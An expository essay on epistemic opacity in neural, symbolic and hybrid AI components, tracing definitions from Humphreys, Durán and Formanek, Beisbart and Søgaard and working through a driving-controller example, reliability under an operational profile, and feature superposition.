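# Epistemic opacity in neural, symbolic and hybrid AI components, and how their reliability can be assessed

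## Neural, symbolic and hybrid components, and the argument that opacity blocks assessment

A process is epistemically opaque to a person when that person does not know everything about how it works that is relevant to whether to believe its result. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term in writing about computer simulation, and philosophers and engineers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). The practical worry is about reliability, because if nobody knows how a component reaches its outputs, it is unclear what would justify an estimate of how often they will be wrong.

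Opacity hardly matters for some uses. When a network proposes candidate drugs and a laboratory then tests each one, the tests catch the errors and the network only speeds up the search. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024) contrasts such cases with safety-critical systems that act in real time, where an independent check is not practical. Cars are the standard example, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) attributes several deaths to failures of systems with learned components in Uber and Tesla cars.

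### The components

A neural component is a part of a system whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum (a common one replaces negative values with zero). The results are the input to the next layer. The last layer's output is the answer, for instance a probability that the photograph contains a red light. The weights are set by a training program rather than by a person. The program usually starts with random weights. It then compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a large set of examples, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these two steps many thousands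 of times.

A symbolic component applies explicit rules, programs or logic to discrete symbols. The rule "If the light is red, stop" is a very small example. A route planner is larger, as is a solver, which searches for a way to satisfy every logical constraint in a list. Symbolic components can be enormous. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that solvers for true-or-false formulas handle problems with millions of variables, which no human could work through.

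The usual case for combining symbolic and learned systems is that they fail in different ways. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, makes a typical version of this argument. It says that people can verify symbolic systems against explicit rules, but that these systems break down in situations the rules do not anticipate. Learned systems, on this account, cope with messy data but do not reliably obey hard rules, and their failures are hard to foresee.

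A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system combines neural and symbolic components that work together. How closely they must work together is a matter of convention. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count a system only if it has an explicit symbolic representation with defined operations, and those operations take a direct part in training or in producing answers. By this definition, a chatbot that writes a formal query, which a separate reasoning program then checks, qualifies, but a chatbot that looks things up in a database does not.

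Hybrids also differ in how the symbolic part uses the network's output. In one common arrangement, the network turns raw data into symbols and the symbolic part reasons with them. In another, the symbolic part checks what the network proposes. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations of Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an example of the second arrangement called a "safety shield". A learned controller picks an action, and a program derived from a written safety requirement either lets the action through or replaces it with a safe one.

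### A driving controller

Researchers on hybrid systems often use a small driving example, which Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, set out. A network takes in an image from a car's camera and reports on two concepts, "red light" and "pedestrian". A written rule then settles what the car does: stop if either is present. (The original has a third concept, "green light", which the stopping rule does not use.)

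Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, put numbers to it. For some image the network might give a probability of 0.9 that there is a red light and 0.2 that there is a pedestrian. One way to apply the rule is to take every combination of the two concepts, work out its probability, and add up the combinations in which the rule requires a stop. If the two concepts are independent, the sum runs as follows:

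- red light and pedestrian: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- red light only: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- pedestrian only: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

The total is 0.92, which leaves 0.08 for driving on, so the car stops.

This design applies the rule to every decision the car makes. Other designs use the rule only during training, to penalize outputs that conflict with it, and the trained network then decides without it. Marconato and colleagues explain that a system trained with the penalty may still break the rule on new images, whereas one that computes its decision through the rule is guaranteed not to output "go" when its own concepts require "stop".

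Developers usually train such a controller on images labelled only with the correct action, stop or go, because labelling every pedestrian and traffic light costs more. The network therefore learns the two concepts indirectly, from whether the final decision was right. This can lead to what the literature calls reasoning shortcuts, in which the network reaches correct decisions using wrong concepts.

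### Three questions to ask of it

Suppose the car brakes on a road that looks empty to its owner. The log shows 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian, and a rule that turns these values into a stop. This is an accurate but partial account of the process. Marra and colleagues call such explanations faithful to the explicit symbolic computation, but add that they do not explain how the neural component produced its symbols. In this case, the log does not record how the neural component arrived at 0.9.

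More elaborate driving models produce longer accounts of the same kind. A sample answer in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) lists 37 objects within detection range and one red light on the route. It puts the light 11.6 metres ahead, while the car needs 12.9 metres, then gives a braking rate for each half-second until the car is nearly at the light. An engineer can check whether the braking follows from the distances, but that check does not show whether there was a light at 11.6 metres.

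Discussing whether anyone can prove anything about the controller requires some terms. A specification is a precise statement of what a component must do. Verification is checking whether the component meets its specification, and validation is checking whether the specification is what people want. (Renkhoff and colleagues use "validation" slightly differently, for the check that the finished system delivers the desired result.) Formal verification is verification by mathematical proof, and it covers every input in a stated set, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried.

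The controller's rule is easy to verify formally. If we treat each concept as either present or absent, there are four combinations. The car must stop in three and may go in one, and a person can check all four in a minute. This check proves that the car stops whenever the network reports a pedestrian, but not that it stops whenever there is a pedestrian. Proving the latter would require a pixel-level definition of which images contain a pedestrian, and the lack of such a definition is the main reason for using a trained network.

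A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Marra and colleagues note that a model may provably satisfy its formal specification yet not behave as its user intended. For example, an ambulance whose controller meets the "stop if either" specification will sit at a red light even with a dying patient on board. Someone has to notice that the specification is wrong for ambulances, because that error can't be found by proving things about the controller.

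The remaining question is how often the controller will fail. A component fails when it does not do what people require of it. Dong and colleagues separate safety-critical misclassifications, such as labelling a red light green, from those that only hurt performance, such as labelling a green light red. The network can also fail without the controller as a whole failing. If the network labels a pedestrian as a red light, for example, the car still stops.

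Reliability is the probability that a component works without failure over a stated number of demands, or hours, in stated conditions of use. The conditions are part of the definition because the same component can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. Engineers describe them with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the component meets in actual use. For a network that sorts images into classes, Dong and colleagues define the probability of misclassification per random input as

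λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is an input, I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the operational profile, which gives the probability density of x as the next input. λ is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies, weighted by how likely each input is to occur.

An invented case shows how much the profile matters. Say the network misclassifies one image in 10,000 by day and one in 100 on rainy nights. In a town where rainy nights supply 1% of the images, λ is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0002, one error in 5,000 images. In a town where they supply 30%, λ is about 0.003, one error in roughly 330. If successive images are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them without an error is (1 − λ) to the power 1,000. That comes to about 82% in the drier town and about 5% in the wetter one. Not one weight in the network has changed. (Independence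 is a simplification, since neighbouring frames of a video look much alike.)

Machine-learning researchers often use "reliability" in a narrower sense. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the field's statistical theory deals with accuracy on new data from the same distribution as the training data. The theory offers no guarantee once the distribution changes, as it would for a network trained in the drier town and sold in the wetter one.

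### The opacity argument

The three questions look separate. One could imagine learning how often the controller fails without learning why it acts. A line of thought found in pieces across engineering and philosophy ties them together, so that a bad answer to the first leads to a bad answer to the last. Put in full, the opacity argument runs:

1. AI components are epistemically opaque.
2. Nobody can understand or verify what is opaque.
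3. Only understanding or verification can warrant a claim about a component's reliability.
4. Therefore nobody can warrant a claim about the reliability of an AI component.

In this argument, we warrant a claim when we have good enough grounds for believing it. We understand a component when we know what produces its outputs well enough to explain them and predict where they will go wrong. The conclusion is about grounds, so it can be true even if the component is excellent. A car's controller might make only one mistake in a billion images, but if the argument is sound, nobody would be entitled to say so, and a regulator would have no basis for allowing the car on the road.

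Few writers assert all of this outright, but Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the assurance of safety-critical computer systems, come close. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they describe a "dependability perspective" on which nobody can assure that a self-driving car's machine-learned picture of the world is accurate. Others take the unreliability of current AI as a reason to build it differently. In *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), d'Avila Garcez argues that hybrid systems can address this unreliability.

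People disagree more sharply about the premises than about the conclusion. On the first premise, Grote and colleagues call machine-learning models "notoriously opaque". *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) extends this claim to hybrids, arguing that interactions between the neural and symbolic parts worsen the opacity. Marra and colleagues reject the premise for many hybrids, which they regard as interpretable by design as long as the symbolic reasoning stays within bounds and the symbols have the same meanings in both parts.

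*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) leans towards the second premise, arguing that black-box behaviour and the usual lack of a formal theory to guarantee that behaviour complicate verification. In contrast, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) reports the formal verification of a safety property for a driving system made of an object-detection network and a second network that selects the action.

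Scorzato supports the third premise, arguing that a model's reliability can't be assessed unless the model is interpretable, and that statistics alone can never suffice. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also support it in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, where they require near-complete understanding of critical components and consider this infeasible for machine learning. Dong and colleagues reject the premise in practice, since they estimate λ for finished networks with a method that does not depend on how the network works inside. Philosophers who defend computational reliabilism also reject it, because they hold that a reliable process can justify belief in a computer's output without transparency.

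## What epistemic opacity is

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives a weaker and a stronger definition of epistemic opacity, and most later writers start from these. In the weaker sense, a process is opaque to a knower X at time t if X does not know every "epistemically relevant" element of the process at that time. The process is essentially opaque, the stronger sense, if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know every such element.

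Both definitions apply to a process. Humphreys insists that a program is a simulation only while a machine runs it. Likewise, the driving controller's weights are a stored list of numbers, and the process is the arithmetic that uses them to turn one camera image into "red light, 0.9".

Opacity is also relative to a knower and a time. A tax program may be opaque to the people who file with it but transparent to the accountant who wrote it. It may also stop being opaque to a newcomer who studies the code for a month. Study can't remove essential opacity, because it results from the knower's nature. Humphreys has human knowers in mind, with their slow arithmetic and limited memories.

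The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is harder to define. The way a computer rounds numbers is clearly relevant, and the colour of its case is not. Humphreys says only that relevance depends on the kind of process, and compares this to mathematical proof. One reader may need a step to accept a theorem, while another finds the same step too trivial to write down.

The word "transparent" means little unless we specify which level of a system it describes, and for whom. An engineer may know a network's algorithm and have read all its code, yet know almost none of the numbers that a single run produces.

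### Surveying every step

Such cases lack what philosophers of mathematics call surveyability. As Beisbart (2021) recounts in *Opacity thought through*, Thomas Tymoczko in 1979 called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand. His example of an unsurveyable proof was Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Their proof relies on more than 1,000 configurations having a certain property, and they needed a computer to show that they do.

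Paul Teller objected that Appel and Haken did survey every configuration, using a computer. If Teller is right, whether something is surveyable or opaque depends on the tools people may use. Beisbart leaves open whether the knower should be a person alone or a person together with a machine.

Length is not always a barrier, since people can share the work. In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser gives the example of teams of human calculators who produced enormous mathematical tables for the new decimal system during the French Revolution. Each calculator needed to understand only one step, and a master mathematician could in principle check the whole. Humphreys doubts that sharing the work would help with most simulations, because they are too fast and complex for any group of people to reproduce.

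Durán's *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science* quotes a passage from Humphreys' 2004 book about computations that have no shortcut, so the result can only be reached by going through every step. Humphreys argues that such a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. He concludes that the need for speed is "the root cause of all epistemic opacity in this area".

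A processor that performs a billion steps a second completes about 32 trillion steps in nine hours. At one step a second, the same computation would take about a million years. Each step is easy, so the thought experiment shows that one cause of opacity is having too many steps for a person to follow in a lifetime. Humphreys does not propose slowing computations down as a remedy. He remarks that a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for prediction, and he thinks philosophers of science should pay more attention to what people can do in practice.

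### Checking and understanding

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, restate the definition more precisely. They treat a computation as an argument for its result, and the relevant elements are the steps of that argument. A process is opaque to a person who lacks access to all the steps and can't survey them. A person lacks access when the machine discards its intermediate values before anyone can see them. Even a person with a complete record may be unable to survey the steps, because that requires checking them.

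Their example of a transparent process is a program that prints "hello world", written in machine code by someone who knows the hardware. She can justify every step without retracing what happens inside each half-adder (a circuit that adds two binary digits), because she already knows how half-adders work. What counts as one step therefore depends on what the person knows.

Durán and Formanek also ask what "impossible" means in the definition of essential opacity. They settle for a common-sense reading, in which a process is essentially opaque to people if they cannot check it with finite time, space and mental ability. They don't use logical impossibility because there is no contradiction in a human checking 32 trillion steps. An appeal to human nature would require an agreed theory of that nature, and an appeal to physics would require a choice of physical theory. Most simulations are opaque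 in the common-sense reading, though Durán and Formanek go on to argue that people may still believe the results if the process is reliable.

Beisbart thinks that Humphreys' definition is unclear and that both versions are too narrow. To "know" an element might mean knowing that it exists, what it does, or that its result is correct. The size of the elements is also a problem. If they are large, such as the state of the whole simulated climate at one moment, a scientist can know them, so the simulation is not opaque by the definition. If they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant, so the simulation is again not opaque. Beisbart grants that Durán and Formanek avoid this problem, since nobody can check the whole computation by hand however one divides it.

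Beisbart's main objection is that someone can check every step of a computation without understanding it. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She knows that a variable v was above 1 at one step and above 0.8 at the step before. She may still not grasp that the earlier value is the reason for the later one, or be able to say what would have happened if a step had gone differently. Beisbart would still call the simulation opaque to her, because she knows the steps but doesn't understand them. He defines a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up and used it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose.

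His example is a British climate model, HadCM3, which predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Knowing why it gave this figure is manageable, since it requires the starting conditions, the model's equations, and good evidence that the program solves them correctly. Understanding why is much harder, because it includes being able to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what would have to change for the rise to be 0.32 metres.

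Scientists can change the clouds in the model and run it again. Beisbart replies that this takes a lot of computing time, and that his definition requires only difficulty. He cites a low-resolution version of HadCM3 that needed about four hours of processor time for each simulated month, so simulating 110 years would take 220 days. This reply makes opacity depend partly on how much computing time a run needs. It also applies poorly to many neural networks, since an engineer can alter an image and rerun a small network in a fraction of a second. Beisbart's other reply, which applies better to neural networks, is that repeated runs usually teach scientists which way an outcome will move but don't let them predict by how much.

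The best defence of the narrower definitions is that Susan's belief that the outcome follows from the model is already justified, even if understanding would satisfy her curiosity. This seems right about the run she has checked, but reliability concerns runs that haven't happened yet. Someone who has verified every multiplication behind "red light, 0.9" knows that the arithmetic was correct for that image, but has learned very little about how well the network will do on a rainy night.

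### Degrees and sources

Opacity in Beisbart's sense comes in degrees. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro argues that Humphreys' kind does too, even though Humphreys' definition is yes-or-no. A process becomes less opaque to someone as they learn more about it, and it can be more opaque to one person than to another at the same time. Essential opacity also comes in degrees, but a given kind of knower can't reduce it below a certain level. Humphreys leaves room for degrees in a footnote that invites readers to define partial and full opacity for themselves. San Pedro does not say how to measure the degrees, and simply counting unknown steps would give trivial and crucial steps equal weight.

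San Pedro also argues that expertise can reduce a simulation's opacity, sometimes to nothing. The angle θ of a pendulum of length L obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Standard methods do not solve this equation, so a computer works out the motion numerically. For small swings, though, sin θ is almost equal to θ (at 10 degrees they differ by about half a percent). Putting θ in place of sin θ gives an equation with a simple solution:

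θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

Here θ₀ is the pendulum's starting angle. Anyone who knows some calculus can check this, so San Pedro counts the new process as fully transparent.

One objection is that an expert who uses the formula is no longer running a computer simulation. San Pedro replies that simulation, broadly understood, includes choosing the model and the approximations, and that calculating values of a cosine is also number-crunching, with fewer steps. Another objection is that the opacity has only moved into the expert's judgement, which San Pedro treats as harder to settle. A simpler problem is that the formula works only for small swings, where θ is close to sin θ. At 90 degrees θ exceeds sin θ by 57%, and for swings that wide the original simulation is as opaque as before. The expert's method therefore helps only where a transparent process can replace the opaque one.

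All these writers connect opacity with somebody's limits. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from the knower's limits and doesn't respond to changes in them. If so, missing skill, poor engineering practice and human nature can't explain those cases. One example (not Alvarado's) is a machine that overwrites its intermediate values as it works and whose input nobody keeps. An investigator who arrives later can't recover the steps, even with perfect memory and unlimited speed, because the information is gone.

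A defender of Humphreys can accept this, because both investigators still lack relevant elements of the process, which makes it opaque to them on the weaker definition. Alvarado's complaint is about why the process is opaque, which affects the remedy. Keeping a log would have helped these investigators, but better training or faster tools would not.

### Four test cases

The rival definitions differ on whether four simple cases are opaque: a pocket calculator multiplying 4,831 by 297; a small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision) shown to someone who has never seen one; a neural network whose weights are all public; and a computation slowed down until it takes a million years to follow.

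| Case | Humphreys | Durán and Formanek | Beisbart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Opaque to a user who has not worked out the steps, but not essentially | Transparent to anyone who can get at the steps and check them | Hardly opaque |
| Decision tree, untrained viewer | Opaque until somebody explains it | Opaque until somebody explains it | Hardly opaque |
| Network with public weights | Opaque, and essentially so if large | Opaque, and essentially so if large | Very opaque, even if fairly small |
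| Million-year computation | Essentially opaque to humans | Essentially opaque to humans | Depends on what it computes |

A user who multiplies 297 by 4,831 on a calculator and reads 1,434,807 off the screen doesn't know the partial products at that moment. If they are relevant, the process is opaque to her, but she could work them out in a couple of minutes. She also knows that changing 297 to 298 would add 4,831 to the result, which is the kind of understanding Beisbart wants.

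He disagrees with the others about the decision tree because he defines opacity relative to the average scientist. He reasons that whatever is opaque to scientists will be opaque to everyone else. But something scientists understand can still be opaque to other people, so his definition leaves out a loan applicant who can't read the decision tree used to reject her application.

*Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* applies Humphreys' definition to the network because there are too many weights to monitor during training, and nobody can easily tell which patterns the finished model uses. Publishing the weights lets anyone repeat the arithmetic. Suppose a small network performs 10 million multiplications per image. A person doing one multiplication a second, eight hours a day, could check one image in about a year, so the run is not essentially opaque. With 10 billion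 multiplications, the check would take about 950 years. Beisbart would call even the small network opaque, because after a year of multiplying, the person would be in Susan's position.

Beisbart's definition of opacity is broader than Durán and Formanek's in Susan's case, but narrower in the case of the slowed computation. That computation takes a million years, so someone who watches it for 40 years sees 0.004% of the steps. Durán and Formanek call a justification surveyable if it is finite and a person can check it in finite time. A million years is finite, but they add that how much time counts depends on the person, so the computation is unsurveyable for humans. Now suppose that the program only adds 1 to a running total, 32 trillion times. Nobody can follow all the steps, but anyone can understand why the total is 32 trillion and what one more addition would do, so the program is barely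 opaque in Beisbart's sense.

These differences affect the opacity argument, which infers that AI components are impossible to understand or verify because they are opaque. We can easily grant that they are opaque in Humphreys' weaker sense, but so is the calculator, and anyone with a pencil can verify its answer. In Beisbart's sense, opaque things are difficult to understand by definition, but that doesn't make them impossible to verify. He describes how scientists verify opaque simulations by running them on problems with known solutions. The argument is strongest for essential opacity, because humans cannot check every step of an essentially opaque process. Even then, it depends on the further claim that verification requires checking every step.

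### Secrecy, complexity, randomness and unpredictability

People confuse opacity with other properties that often accompany it, such as secrecy. A company's unpublished software may be opaque to outsiders but transparent to its own programmers, and publishing it would remedy that. A large network remains opaque even when its weights are published, as noted above.

Complexity is more closely related to opacity, and San Pedro treats a complete lack of complexity as the ideal of transparency. But a process can have either one without the other. In the game of life, a simulation on a grid of squares, each square lives or dies according to a very simple rule about its neighbours. Beisbart points out that such simulations are still opaque, because people find it very hard to understand how their outcomes arise. Conversely, the French tables were an enormous undertaking, but their master mathematician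 could check them.

A process can be random without being opaque. When friends roll a die to decide who washes up, they know everything relevant about how the decision was made. A trained image classifier is opaque even though it usually performs the same arithmetic each time it is given the same image.

Opacity is also different from unpredictability. A few steps of the game of life on a small board can surprise a player who can still easily check each step. A refrigerator's owner can predict that the milk will stay cold, perhaps without knowing how the refrigerator works.

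### "Humphreys opacity" in language models

In 2026 Schliesser took the idea up again in a series of blog posts and named it "Humphreys opacity". Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, describes it as the inability to follow a process from a known input to a known, desirable output in time for the person responsible for the decision. Opacity in this sense depends on a deadline and a particular role. It also depends partly on cost, since an organisation could often follow more of the steps if it were willing to pay. He allows that some opacity may instead be a feature of reality.

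*On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) applies the idea to large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to a model's output as it produces them, and Schliesser thinks it far from obvious that they always could afterwards. He worries most about whether people can learn from a model's failures. Air crash investigators work backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorder to the cause. Language models have no equivalent of the recorder, and an investigator may be unable to say with confidence which instructions or internal states led to a harmful output.

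One reader commented that by this standard refrigerators and mountain bikes are opaque, because he has no idea how they work. Another replied that opacity depends on whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the causes of a failure, not on what one person knows. Schliesser answered that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so it depends on the circumstances.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented that relying on a language model is much like relying on a human expert, whose reasoning is also hidden. Schliesser agreed, having already written that human minds are often opaque to one another in this sense. Another commenter, D. S. Battistoli, argued that a ruler puzzled by a bureaucracy's decision can send an auditor to find out what happened, but no auditor, however much time they have, can map how a language model produced its output. Schliesser was sympathetic but did not rule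 out that future models will be easier to audit.

Following a process in time to act on it is different from reconstructing it afterwards, and both matter for the driving controller. Nobody can follow the network's arithmetic in the moment before the car brakes, so it can't help a passenger decide whether to grab the wheel. An accident investigator has months, and can repeat every multiplication if the manufacturer has kept the image and the weights. She would then know exactly what the network computed, but would still have to find out why it classified an empty road as a red light.

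## Which features of neural networks make them opaque

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, distinguishes three kinds of transparency that help describe the position of the accident investigator, who has all the arithmetic but no explanation. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the code ran on a particular machine with particular data. According to Creel, a person can have any one of these without the other two.

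Different errors can go unnoticed at each level. Climate modellers often add local fixes that make a model work but have no basis in theory, and these can unintentionally change the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same function with two standard software packages and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. Cosmic rays flip bits in telescopes carried by balloons, and reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal this.

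A trained network involves two algorithms: the learning algorithm, which engineers write and know well, and the learned procedure, which turns pixels into a label such as "red light". Creel concludes that deep networks lack functional transparency because an investigator can trace every unit's response to an image, but this does not show how the learned procedure produces the result or how much each unit contributed.

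The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes how-opacity, which is ignorance of how a network changes in response to its training data, from what-opacity, which is ignorance of what it has learned, meaning the features of the data that make its predictions succeed. Boge argues that researchers can reduce either one without reducing the other. As an example of reducing what-opacity, he cites Chang and colleagues (2018), who studied networks that distinguish traces of a hypothetical particle from background events. They learned what the networks relied on, without studying how training had changed them, by removing information about one physical quantity at a time and measuring how far performance fell. In one version of the physics, removing information about the particle's mass was enough to ruin the predictions. In another, the network still had some success until they also removed a quantity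 related to the angles at which particles fly apart.

They could do this because they used simulated data and already knew which quantities might matter. An engineer can test the driving controller in a similar way, for instance by covering other cars' brake lights in an image and checking whether "red light" disappears, but she can only test the causes she thinks of.

### Søgaard's test

Anders Søgaard asked in 2024 which properties of neural networks make them opaque. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights resulted from its training data. A doctor can explain a diagnosis in two similar ways, by pointing to a patch on an X-ray that looks like a tumour or by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

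To test whether a property makes a model opaque, Søgaard adds it in the most natural way to a model that people accept as transparent. If the model becomes opaque, that property is sufficient for opacity. Removing a property from a network and checking whether the network becomes transparent would be a poor test, because opacity may have several sources, just as a book with a difficult topic and long sentences will still be hard to read if the sentences are shortened.

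His starting models are a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies together a separate probability for each feature of the input. Both are simple enough to work through by hand. These are his verdicts:

| Property | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size (many parameters) | Yes | No |
| Continuity (values on a continuous scale) | No | No |
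| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Parameters without defined meaning | No | No |
| Incremental training | No | Yes, unless the method guarantees the same result in any order |

Size causes inference-opacity because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Suppose a classifier judges whether a film review is positive. For a short review, someone can explain that eight positive words outweighed four negative ones. As reviews get longer, the list of relevant words becomes too long to keep in mind. A decision tree with a million nested conditions is also too large to follow. However, size doesn't cause training-opacity, because each probability in a naive Bayes classifier is a simple statistic, such as the share of positive reviews that contain the word "good", which anyone can recalculate from the data no matter how many other probabilities there are.

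Continuous values do not make neural networks opaque. Naive Bayes classifiers also use them, yet are easy to understand when small. Rounding all of a network's weights to two values would therefore not make it transparent.

Nonlinearity does not make a model opaque either, as small decision trees show. One of Søgaard's trees puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. No weighted sum of colour and shape can separate these classes, but the rule is easy to follow. The nonlinear functions in networks are often as simple as a tax that starts above a certain income. Søgaard chains two such functions. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and the second turns its input y into 4y + 3 if y is above 15. Otherwise, each leaves its input unchanged. Inputs up to 15 stay the same, inputs between 15 and 30 become 4x + 3, and larger ones become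 12x + 19. A longer chain would be harder to follow, which he attributes to its size.

Some philosophers think neural networks are opaque because nobody defines what the units between input and output stand for. Søgaard compares these units to compound variables, which don't necessarily make a model hard to understand. For example, physicists calculate momentum from mass, which is volume times density, and a small decision tree that uses mass is still easy to understand.

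In incremental training, a network learns from small batches of data in sequence, and each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one. An invented example shows why the order matters. A tiny network has two weights, both starting at zero, and two inputs, the redness and brightness of an image patch relative to the average. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products, and outputs "red light" if the sum is above zero. Whenever it misses a red light, the training program adds each input to its weight. The training data are two red lights, with inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2).

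If (2, 1) comes first, the network misclassifies it, and the weights become (2, 1). The network then gets (1, 2) right, since 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, so training ends. In the opposite order, the weights end up as (1, 2). Both networks classify both training examples correctly. But for a new patch with inputs (1, −1), the sum is 1 in the first network and −1 in the second, so only the first outputs "red light". Someone who had the training data but didn't know its order couldn't explain why the networks disagree.

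The order does not affect inference-opacity. Søgaard points out that a network's random starting weights could, by chance, equal the final weights of a trained network. The two networks would be equally hard to understand, although one had never seen any data.

A manufacturer can keep the starting weights and the order of the images, which preserves the information that is usually lost. But for a network with millions of weights, the record of every adjustment would be far too large for anyone to take in.

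### Properties in combination

If size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque, then a large enough symbolic model, such as a decision tree or a list of rules, is inference-opaque too, even if every condition in it is in plain English.

Size affects the opacity of different models differently. A balanced decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions has about a million endpoints, but each decision depends on only 20 answers. Nobody can grasp the whole tree, but a loan applicant can still find out why she was rejected. (Creel warns that being able to follow one path through a program, such as one that ends immediately in an error message, doesn't make the whole program transparent.) A long list of rules is harder to trace than the tree if the first matching rule decides the outcome, because an output from rule 5,000 also depends on the previous 4,999 rules not matching. In a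 densely connected network, a large share of the weights may affect every output, so there is usually no short path to follow.

Properties that don't make a network opaque individually might therefore do so in combination. Søgaard gives two replies to this objection. First, some networks lack one or more of the five properties, since they use two-valued weights or have no nonlinear functions. Second, other learning methods combine large size, undefined parameters and incremental training, yet small models of these kinds are still easy to understand. He has found no small model that is inference-opaque and suggests that none exists, but he admits he has no proof that size is the only source of opacity.

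These replies don't rule out that other properties make a large model more opaque. In a linear model, even one with a million weights, making one pixel brighter by a certain amount always changes the score by the same amount, whatever the other pixels are. In a nonlinear network, the effect of that pixel can depend on all the others. The philosopher John Zerilli therefore holds that people can inspect a large linear model piece by piece, even if they can't take it in all at once. Søgaard answers that a small nonlinear rule can be perfectly clear, such as one that calls a prediction confident if its probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. This example shows that nonlinearity is harmless in small models, which is compatible with Zerilli's point about large ones.

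Some small models also seem hard to understand. One such model takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x) in each of 50 rounds, and outputs "yes" if the final result is above one half. Its only parameter is the 4. Yet changing the fourth decimal place of the starting number usually leads to an unrelated result well before the fiftieth round, and we can say little about why 0.3 gives the answer it does beyond listing the rounds. Søgaard could reply that 50 rounds make a large computation. This would preserve his hypothesis, but "size" would then have to include the number of steps as well as parameters.

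### More features than neurons

Networks are also hard to inspect piece by piece because their neurons often have no single meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most neurons in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, although the same layer can also contain neurons with one meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It can do this if each feature corresponds to a pattern of activity across several neurons.

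Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea by fitting red, green and blue into two neurons. The same numbers work for a layer of the driving network that has two neurons and must represent three features:

- red light: (1, 0)
- pedestrian: (−0.5, 0.87)
- wet road: (−0.5, −0.87)

On a graph, the three features' pairs of numbers are arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. When several features are present, their pairs are added together, number by number. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how a later layer can recover the features. For each feature, the layer multiplies each of the two neurons' activity by the corresponding number in the feature's pair, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

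If there is only a red light, the activity is (1, 0). The sums are 1 for red light and −0.5 for each of the other features, so setting negative sums to zero gives exactly the right result. With a red light and a pedestrian, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the layer recovers both features at half strength and no wet road. If all three features are present, the activity is (0, 0), the same as when none are, so no method can tell these two cases apart. The arrangement is useful only if the features rarely occur together. If each appeared independently in 1% of images, all three would appear together in one image in a million.

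Nobody can say what either neuron means by itself. The first has a value of −0.5 both when there is a pedestrian and when the road is wet. This is a problem for Søgaard's comparison with mass, which is a compound variable but has one clear meaning. He could fairly reply that anyone can understand this layer by reading the three lines above. But when there are thousands of neurons and no such list, the lack of defined meanings makes size harder to cope with, because an engineer can't go through the network unit by unit as she could the questions in a tree.

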